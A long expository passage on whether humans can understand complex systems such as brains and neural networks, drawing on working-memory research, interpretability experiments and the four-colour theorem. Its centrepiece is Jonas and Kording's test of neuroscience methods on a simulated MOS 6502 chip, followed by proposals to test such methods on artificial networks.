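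If this quantity is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, there is a three-way interaction. If the size of that difference also depends on whether the cakes are rich or low-fat, there is a four-way interaction. Each variable had two values, so a graph of a two-way interaction has four bars, and each extra variable doubles the number. A person can't work out an interaction from only some of its bars, which makes it hard to split the problem into easier ones. Problems with more variables could also have been harder simply because they had more bars, so Halford and colleagues compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also has eight bars.

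People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, adds that their confidence also fell, and that some said things like "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process together. A study of thirty people doing one kind of puzzle can't establish an exact number. Researchers also still disagree about what limits working memory, according to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*. The limit might come from the number of objects, the number of relations between them, or interference among memories.

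The limit applies only to variables that people must consider together. The equation for gas pressure, *PV* = ⅓*Nmv*², has five variables, but doubling the number of molecules in a container of fixed size doubles the pressure whatever their mass and speed. A student can therefore learn each variable's effect separately. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the values of thousands of others, so nobody can learn those effects separately.

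### Overestimating one's own understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Other researchers later used two of the studies to calculate an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

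One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone who can't connect their phone to a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want instructions rather than an account of radio waves. They can have a good predictive understanding of the speaker but hardly any mechanistic understanding.

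In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues had 240 people each explain one device and then rate again how well they understood six. Their ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell by about half as much as other people's. Some of the drop therefore comes just from being asked twice. The rest may come from people becoming humbler about what they know in general, rather than from discovering a gap in what they know about the device they explained, which is the usual reading.

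Gaviria and Corredor tested whether a small working memory causes the illusion. They had 255 students rate their understanding of historical events while some of them also had to remember harder patterns of dots and syllables. The harder memory tasks had no direct effect on how much the students overestimated their understanding. Students who did badly on the memory tasks did overestimate more, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Whatever the cause, a person's own rating is weak evidence that they understand something, and a test of what they can do is better evidence.

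### Stepping through a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave computer scientists one such test. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. "Reasonable" is vague, but that matters little for large networks because people calculate so slowly. Four months of nonstop multiplication, for example, is too long by any standard.

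A decision tree sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. A person couldn't take in the whole tree but could follow one case through it by answering twenty questions. Lipton therefore distinguished two kinds of simulatability, one based on a model's total size and the other on the computation for one prediction. He also denied that decision trees and linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results, are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a deep tree.

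Researchers still use his definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) aims for simulatability by limiting the depth of decision trees and searching for short formulas. Measuring simulatability requires testing people, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no agreed way to do this. Its survey counted how many multiple-choice questions people answered correctly about what a formula would output.

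Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked what people gain from a model they can simulate. They recorded their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some people could see how many dollars the model added for each feature, while others saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary flats, so differences in how people did came from how the researchers presented the model. For each flat, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

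In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-feature model were best at guessing what their model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and couldn't see inside it. On ordinary flats, people would on average have done better to accept the model's prediction than to adjust it.

The last two flats each had one bedroom but an unusual number of bathrooms, two in one and three in the other. The models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced both flats too high. For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

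Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note on the screen pointed out the unusual flats to some people, and for them the disadvantage of seeing inside the model almost disappeared. People who saw all eight numbers were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw none, although the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

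The researchers recruited members of the public online, and a professional might have spotted the odd flats. Still, the experiments separate the ability to calculate everything in a model correctly from the ability to notice what is missing from it, and noticing that requires knowing about flats. The models went wrong because they left out the interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, since a third bathroom adds much less value to a flat with one bedroom.

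### Grouping parts into modules

People often get round the limit by treating several things as one, which psychologists call chunking. *Planning Following Stroke* gives speed as an example. Speed is distance divided by time, which relates three variables, but a driver can read it from the position of a single needle. While the driver thinks of speed only as the needle's position, they can't tell how it would change if the same journey took longer. People can also split a task into steps and do them in order. Halford and colleagues had to choose unfamiliar problems to prevent people from using either method.

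A person can cover a very large system by chunking repeatedly. Someone who groups parts in fours, then groups those groups in fours, and continues for twelve levels can cover 4¹² parts, or more than sixteen million, without considering more than four things at a time. Engineers understand a microprocessor this way, grouping transistors into logic gates and gates into larger units such as adders.

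However, dividing a system into modules helps only if each module can be understood mostly on its own. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each module interact strongly and the modules interact only weakly. Each module then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. An adder is a good module because an engineer can describe how its output depends on its inputs without mentioning transistors. The brainstem cells that mix three commands for eye movement are harder to group into modules, since no cell belongs to only one command. Simon suspected that complex systems without a hierarchy of modules, if any exist, might be largely beyond people's understanding.

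A person who uses modules never has the whole system in mind. They know what each module does for the one above it, and they can look inside whichever module a question is about. This doesn't meet Lipton's strictest standard, that a person can contemplate an entire model at once. But hardly anyone would deny that a chip designer understands chips, so that standard seems too strict.

### Leaving the working to paper or a computer

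Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without pencil and paper. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that paper can sometimes be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as someone who had memorized the address would.

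Even if they are right about Otto, the notebook solves only part of the problem, because it stores facts that he reads one at a time. If it contained a network's weights, he would still have to relate thousands of them to one another. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to information can also make people overestimate their understanding, because they believe they already know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI.

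A computer can carry out steps of reasoning as well as store information. The best-known case is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two countries that share a border the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976, after more than a thousand hours of computer time.

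A person can follow the plan of the proof. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Put a dot in each country, join the dots of neighbouring countries, and add lines until every region between the lines is a triangle. A drawing like this with *V* dots has 3*V* − 6 lines. Each line has two ends, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 6*V* − 12, an average of less than six per country. So at least one country has five neighbours or fewer.

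If that country has three neighbours or fewer, we can shrink it until it disappears. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. When we put the country back, at least one of the four colours is free for it, which contradicts the assumption that the map needed five. In 1879 Alfred Kempe found a way of swapping colours that works for a country with four neighbours, and he thought he had dealt with five neighbours as well. Percy Heawood found the mistake in the five-neighbour case in 1890.

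Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements of countries. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer checked that it couldn't contain any of them. So no such map exists. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof-checking program had verified a complete proof.

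No one can survey all the cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but people understand the theorem better than they understand why draughts is a draw. They know why a successful check would settle the question, where Kempe's easy argument fails, and why five colours are enough, which Heawood proved in about a page by repairing that argument. But the only reason they can give for why every arrangement on the list passes is that the computer checked each one. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accept the theorem are partly relying on something like an experiment.

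In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, but they also wanted to understand a proof of it. Gonthier's later check supports his view, because it gave people an excellent reason to stop worrying about errors but didn't explain why the theorem is true.

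### Dividing the knowledge among people

Most scientists rely on other people's work at least as much as on computers. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors on how long certain subatomic particles last. The physicists had spent decades of combined working time collecting and analysing the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and Hardwig reported that many of the physicists on such a paper wouldn't know how a colleague had arrived at a given number in it. He concluded that if anyone knows the result, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does.

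Psychologists have reached a similar view of how people manage with so little detail in their heads. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, describes ordinary people as having skeletal expectations about how things work and some ability to judge and rely on experts. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' understanding may be similar, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to make good use of what other people understand. But according to research that Gaviria and Corredor review, people overestimate their knowledge of a topic more when they think others in their community understand it well.

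Hardwig was writing about knowledge, and understanding is harder to pass on. A physicist can tell a colleague how long a particle lasts, and the colleague then knows it but can't work out from that what the figure would have been if one detector had been faulty. The team might work that out together if the person who knows the detector tells the person who analyses the data what would have changed. This works when the members need to send one another only short messages. If every part of the system affected every other, they would have to tell one another nearly everything, and someone would again have to hold it all in mind. People can therefore divide up an explanation most easily when the system has modules, which is also when one person could chunk it.

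### Does understanding have to end in a mind?

One argument that a person still needs a model in mind is that someone has to interpret an answer, notice if it looks wrong, and decide what to ask next. In the experiment with the flats, people who had no model to consult estimated the price of the flat with two bathrooms better than people who had one, because the model's high figure apparently drew the others' estimates upwards. Their own rough idea of flats protected them. A team whose members only pass numbers along could fail to catch a bad one. De Regt's criterion also supports this side, since it requires scientists to see the consequences of a theory without exact calculation, and a computer's output is an exact calculation.

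One objection to requiring a model that a person can hold in mind is that it makes understanding depend on the size of human working memory, which has nothing to do with how brains or networks work. Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, argue that this limit has already distorted psychology. Many of the field's theories describe the mind with only two dimensions or two processes, such as fast and slow thinking. They think this is partly because psychologists' training emphasises experiments with two factors, and partly because people can't reason in many more dimensions. In economic games, for example, people rarely think more than two steps ahead of their opponents. They recommend mathematical models that make precise predictions, even when the models are hard to picture. If scientists accept only theories they can hold in mind, they will keep finding two-part theories whether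 or not the mind is that simple, though the popularity of these theories doesn't show that they are wrong.

In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries accepts that understanding needs a mind. He thinks neuroscientists might one day have all the knowledge they need about the brain and still be unable to understand it. He suggests they could settle for predicting the effects of treatments well enough to repair the brain.

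Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of understanding. Intuitive understanding has to be in someone's head by definition. A group with a computer can have predictive understanding that none of its members has alone, and it can have mechanistic understanding if its members can connect their parts of the explanation. It is much less plausible that any understanding would remain in the written record once the people were gone. Thurston had seen something similar in mathematics. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that most other mathematicians left the subject within a few years, though many problems were still open. His results were in print, but in a form that outsiders found hard to learn from. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time helping others learn to think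 about them as he did. He had come to believe that mathematical understanding exists in the minds of a community and in how its members talk to one another, and that papers carry only part of it.

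## What happened when neuroscience's methods were tried on a microprocessor?

If scientists can't find an explanation of the brain that a person can hold in mind, there may not be one, or their methods may miss it. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, tried neuroscience's methods on a computer chip, which does have such an explanation. Engineers designed the chip and students learn how it works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer. They found patterns much like those in brain recordings, but very little that engineers would call an explanation.

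### A broken radio

They took the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he complained that about 10,000 papers a year were appearing on this process, and that people in fields like his seemed to understand less as they learned more facts. His former mathematics teacher had recommended testing a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred parts, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

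Lazebnik's biologists know only that the radio is supposed to play music. They buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stops the music. One of them finds a wire that the radio can't do without. It leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and the two camps quarrel until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognise the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands.

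Lazebnik allowed that this approach would sometimes fix the radio. If one part is black and smells burnt, the biologists can replace it. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could fix that radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each part, and an engineer can recognize modules such as an amplifier even in an unfamiliar device. Biologists' diagrams of proteins joined by arrows rarely allow any calculation. He did not accept that cells are too complex for engineers' methods. He argued that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one, and that systems look less complex to people who understand them.

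*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about neuroscience. One researcher measures the heat from each part of a computer as it works, and another studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. A third pushes an electrode into the arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that is active for some numbers and not others, and concludes that the region represents numbers. The spot actually carries one binary digit of the computer's code for a number. Both stories are good satire but weak evidence, because Lazebnik and Brown decided what their characters would find, whereas Jonas and Kording did the experiments.

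### The chip and its explanation

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can pass between the other two. From the wiring, the team simulated every transistor and wire accurately enough to run the original games.

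Many neuroscientists would love to have as much information about a brain as Jonas and Kording had about the chip. They had a complete connectome, recordings of every unit at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, and the ability to alter any part. They could also predict perfectly what the chip would do next by running the simulation. They hoped to get around a problem that Jonas described in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists can't test their analysis methods until they have the large datasets they are planning to collect, and they can't tell whether those datasets will be useful until they have tested the methods.

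For their standard of a satisfying understanding, they took the explanation that most computer science undergraduates learn. The chip repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores of one byte each. To see how it adds, one looks inside the arithmetic unit and finds an adder for eight binary digits. The adder consists of one-bit adders, which work much as people do when they add in columns, each handling one column and passing a 1 to the next when there is something to carry. A one-bit adder consists of logic gates. One common gate is called NAND, and for inputs *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, its output is

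NAND(*a*, *b*) = 1 − *ab*

So the output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. In this kind of chip, engineers can build the gate by placing two transistors in a row between the output wire and ground. When both inputs are 1, both transistors switch on and the output falls to 0. When either input is 0, another component holds the output at 1.

With modules like these, nobody has to think about 3,510 transistors at once, and the account of the instruction cycle doesn't mention transistors. Jonas and Kording also discussed Marr's levels of analysis, but they mainly wanted neuroscience's methods to provide this link between the small parts and the computation.

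The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Instead, Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game starting up.

### Wiring and damage

They began with the wiring. In earlier work, they had developed a method for finding types of neuron in a connectome. It sorts units into groups so that the chance of a connection between two units depends on their groups and the distance between them. They had tried this method on the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. One of the resulting groups contained the transistors that store a digit in time with the chip's clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled how data moved between the registers and a shared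 set of wires.

The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a scientist would be wrong to think these groups were different kinds of component, like different kinds of neuron. The groups reflect the transistors' places in the circuit. They are still meaningful, because storing and inverting are real jobs, and finding them was arguably the paper's most informative result. But a list of jobs doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers, and Jonas and Kording thought it fell far short of an understanding. They didn't conclude that connectomes are useless, and they could not have simulated the chip without this one.

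Neuroscientists also study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal or a patient can't do without it. Jonas and Kording copied this by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference to any game. For another 1,560, it stopped all three. Of the rest, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

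Even the 186 transistors that look interesting do simple jobs, such as helping to add, whatever the game. Jonas and Kording knew this, so they were joking when they suggested that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The NAND gate shows how such a result could come about. If the transistor for input *a* is stuck on, the gate behaves as if *a* were always 1, and its output becomes 1 − *b*. This is wrong only when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Suppose this combination occurs at a moment when the output matters while Donkey Kong is starting up, but never at such a moment in the other two games. Damaging the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, although the gate does the same job in all three games. The transistor's apparent specialisation could disappear if someone tested a fourth game or ran the other two for longer.

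### Recording the transistors

Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of what the animal sees, which gives a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording drew one for each transistor by treating every switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and comparing the rate of these switches with the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clear peak. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these, none of which is directly related to the brightness of the screen. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's work and the pixels on the screen differed between stages of the game. A neuron could likewise be tuned to something that it plays no part in computing.

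They then looked at 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. At each moment, they noted which of the 64 had just switched on, which gave a "word" of 64 ones and zeros. Most pairs of transistors were so weakly correlated that it seemed reasonable to treat them all as independent. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the data, the number of transistors active at the same moment no longer followed the same distribution, so the transistors must have been acting together after all. This can happen because weak correlations add up. If *N* units each have variance *σ*², and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their total activity is

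*Nσ*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 64 units, a correlation of 0.05 between each pair makes the variance of their summed activity about four times as large as it would be if the units were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and a strong effect across the group in real neurons, and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. In the chip, it comes from simple switches and doesn't help anyone find the adder.

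Electrodes in the brain can also pick up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, and brain scanners average over whole regions. Jonas and Kording made similar measurements by adding up the switching in several areas of the chip. The results resembled brain signals. Each area had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency *f* roughly in proportion to 1/*f*^α, where α is a constant. Neuroscientists often take this pattern, called a power law, as a sign that the brain operates near a critical point, close to tipping from one kind of activity into another. This is hard to believe of a processor, whose rhythms are by-products of whatever it is computing and reveal little about how information moves through it. Jonas and Kording said they had expected the chip's signals to have much sharper peaks.

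From the same signals they tried to work out which areas influence which, with a method called Granger causality. Suppose *X* and *Y* are the activity of two areas over time. A researcher first predicts *Y* from its own past, and then adds the past of *X*:

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *a*ₖ*Y*ₜ₋ₖ + *b*₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₜ₋ₖ + error

If the *X* terms reduce the error, the researcher draws an arrow from *X* to *Y*. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps and a version of the method that also accounts for the other areas. Some of the results were right and others were misleading, and someone who didn't already know the chip couldn't have told which were which. The arrows correctly showed that the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, affects the chip's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But in Donkey Kong an arrow joined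 two parts of the decoder, although decoding is independent, and in Pitfall there was no arrow from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator does affect them.

The last method took in all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording put the data in a large table *X*, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time, and looked for smaller tables *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that

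*X* ≈ *WH*

*H* holds a few signals that vary over time, and *W* holds how strongly each transistor follows each signal. They chose six signals because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six closely matched the chip's clock, another matched a second clock signal that runs opposite to it, and a third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

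These findings are true and quite impressive, since the chip really does have a two-phase clock. When neuroscientists get a similar match, they usually take it as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. But knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory falls far short of knowing how it processes anything. Jonas and Kording also helped the method considerably, because they had a list of 25 meaningful signals to compare with and chose the number six by hand. They thought the method might do better if it had data from a wider range of games and could represent nonlinear relations and hierarchy.

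### What the failure means

The chip's explanation fits in a few pages of a textbook, and these methods missed nearly all of it. A scientist who had only these methods' results might well have decided that the chip was too complicated to have a short explanation. So if the same methods yield no short explanation of a brain, that is only weak evidence that the brain lacks one. The chip isn't evidence that the brain has one either, since the chip has a neat hierarchy because people had to design it. Jonas and Kording left both possibilities open. If the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, guessing and testing may never arrive at an answer.

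The study may make the methods look a little worse than they are, because Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked and mostly judged each method separately. A team trying to understand an unfamiliar chip could have combined the findings about the clock, the memory signal, the inverters and the registers' influence on the accumulator, and perhaps formed a useful hypothesis about what sort of machine it was, though it could also have spent years studying the rhythms without forming one.

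The work divided neuroscientists before it was published. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said that when he presented it at a workshop, some people said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed something most thoughtful people in the field believed but hadn't said aloud.

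Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains evolved rather than being designed, that their responses vary, and that when one circuit fails, others can often compensate. A chip can run different programs without changing, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", and the connections change whenever the animal learns. He saw no reason why methods for understanding one should work on the other.

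Jonas and Kording accepted the differences but replied that most of them should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it contains no randomness. It is also tiny, and experimenters can reach every part. This is a good reply for lesions, because if other circuits in a brain take over when one is damaged, the effects of damage will be even harder to interpret than in a chip. The reply is less convincing for methods that average over an area. An average is informative when neighbouring units do similar things, as neurons in the same part of the brain often do, but neighbouring transistors may carry unrelated digits. Jonas and Kording admitted that tuning curves may also be easier to justify for brains, because brain areas are more strongly modular. They added that this modularity may be an illusion, since careful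 studies have found very varied responses within a single area.

Others thought the test was unfair. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University agreed with Jonas and Kording's general point, but told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one group's failure can't be compared with the work of a whole field that has decades to develop special tools and theories. Jonas and Kording had themselves called their use of the methods naïve. They chose techniques that graduate students learn in courses, and thought newer ones might reveal more. They also thought theory would have helped, because if someone had suspected that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Lewicki made a similar point by noting that astronomers had recorded the planets' movements in great detail long before Newton explained them. Both sides seem to agree that these methods would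 not be enough without better theories, and to disagree mainly about how soon those theories are likely to come.

Jonas and Kording also didn't try an obvious experiment. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggested controlling the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it works, then on a handful to discover the logic gates, and then on larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might reveal the whole hierarchy. It probably would for the chip, if the experimenter could tell which transistors belong together. But nobody yet knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

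Jonas and Kording conceded most readily that starting a game doesn't isolate any one function. They wrote that the lesions could have been much more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single piece of arithmetic at every step. They could in principle have written code to make it do so, but nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. Even the simple tasks neuroscientists set involve attention, other kinds of thought and more than one sense.

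Benster describes an experiment that used a narrow task. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues moved stripes beneath zebrafish larvae, which swam as if to hold their place in a current. The researchers recorded nearly every neuron in the brain, picked out small groups whose activity followed the swimming, and destroyed them with a laser. They expected some of the effects, such as weaker swimming after damage to cells involved in arousal. But after they destroyed an area that supposedly helps control swimming and posture, the fish swam more often. Even with a narrow task, the lesions weren't easy to interpret. The researchers then stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded, which is much closer to what Benster recommends for the chip.

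### Testing the same tools on neural networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing the methods on artificial networks, which have more in common with a brain than a chip does. Researchers can experiment on them as freely as on the simulated chip, but their units are more like neurons, and activity in some networks predicts activity in the visual cortex of primates. Lindsay didn't claim that networks and brains work in the same way, and a good tool should be able to reveal that two systems work differently. A fair test requires only that the system satisfy the tool's assumptions. But most networks have nothing much like the brain's rhythms or local electrical signals, so researchers couldn't easily use them to test the methods that Jonas and Kording tried for analysing these.

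Lindsay regarded it as an advantage that researchers usually don't know how a trained network works, as they do with the chip. People who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge led them there. They may also design methods that can find only the simple kinds of mechanism they already expect. Lindsay would have researchers use a method's result to predict the outcome of a new experiment on the network, and then do that experiment, instead of checking the result against a known answer.

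As an example, she imagined a network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. A method called demixed principal component analysis looks for a few patterns of activity that each depend on one thing, such as the digit in the picture or the kind of noise covering it. If every pattern depends on both, the result is inconclusive. Patterns that separate cleanly suggest that the network keeps information about the digit apart from information about the noise. If that is right, the network should recognise digits better when the researcher removes the noise patterns from its activity.

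Lindsay would grade each use of a tool by how far it gets along this path. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, the next is for results that give some intuition but suggest no experiment, the third is for results that do suggest one, and the highest is for results whose experiment comes out as predicted. She wanted researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, so that others also hear about the analyses that came to nothing. The grading still depends on judgement, for instance about whether a result is clear enough to act on, but a method needs much more than interesting-looking results to score well.

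One objection is that networks may have no short explanation for any tool to find. Lillicrap and Kording think many current methods may be unable to give neuroscientists what they want. Lindsay replied that if the possibility that no short explanation exists makes networks a bad test, it raises the same doubt about brains. She thought it reasonable to expect some description of a network shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. If people tried hard with many tools and still found nothing simple, neuroscientists ought to know that too.

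By 2022, researchers had used artificial networks to check some of neuroscience's common methods. Several groups, including Ari Morcos and colleagues, had tested whether sharply tuned units matter more to a network's performance. Neuroscientists had assumed for decades that strong tuning in a neuron is a guide to what its part of the brain does. In the networks, the tuning of single units mattered far less than this assumption would suggest, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. The tuned transistors in the chip had been misleading in much the same way, but that could be explained by how different a chip is from a brain. This explanation is weaker for a network trained to recognise images, because its units work more like neurons than transistors do.

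Another popular tool, representational similarity analysis, measures how different a system's activity is for each pair of inputs and compares the resulting table of differences with another system's. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) examined it in recurrent networks, in which units can feed their activity back to one another over time. They found that the comparison partly reflected features unrelated to what the networks computed, so two networks could look different even if they were doing the same job in the same way. Certain features of how the activity changed over time gave more consistent information about the computation. This result gave neuroscientists a reason to choose one method over another. Jonas and Kording's study had offered little guidance on that choice because they found no method that came close to explaining their chip.

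## Should neuroscience explain the trained network or the recipe that made it?

Two years after the chip study, Kording and Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested that neuroscientists might be trying to explain the wrong thing. Lillicrap and Kording teach students the short code that defines an artificial network, and the students learn to build other networks from it, but nobody has found a way to teach the trained weights. They thought the same might be true of brains, so they argued that neuroscientists should study the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (which units can connect to which), the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how each weight changes). They proposed replacing the question of how the brain works with "how it learns to work".

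Roughly, they argue that people have so far understood complicated things only through compact descriptions. A network that does a complicated task well must contain a great deal of information about a complicated world, so no compact description of it could do the task as well. The recipe, however, is compact. They add that brains also learn by changing their connections, so a trained brain is probably at least as hard to describe as a trained network, while the rules by which it develops and learns may be much simpler.

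### Tic-tac-toe and Go

There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but Lillicrap and Kording note that a player needs only three rules to never lose. The most important are to complete your own line if you can and otherwise to block your opponent's. In Go, which is played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, nobody knows a short set of rules for playing well, or even for judging who is ahead. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them would still improve a lot by learning the rest. People have written books of advice on Go for centuries without getting the whole skill on paper.

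To show how large the problem is, they estimate the number of reasonably likely games by allowing 800 moves with 100 possibilities each:

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

A fact that ruled out half of these games would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. It would take about 5,300 such facts to single out one game.

A game can have a huge number of possible plays and still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large heaps the number of possible games is astronomical, but a player in a winning position can always win by leaving an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other. Many people have looked for a short strategy for Go and failed. That is a good reason to doubt that one exists, and better evidence than the number of possible games, but it is not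 proof.

### Balloons, genes and gases

Lillicrap and Kording's more general reason for expecting long descriptions is that the world is full of peculiarities. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No one could derive any of these facts from the others, and presumably no one is born knowing them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. Storing just one kilobyte about each would take 30 megabytes, and Lillicrap and Kording think the true amount could be far larger. They accept that some tasks, such as that of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, involve only a simple part of the world, and that scientists should be good at modelling those.

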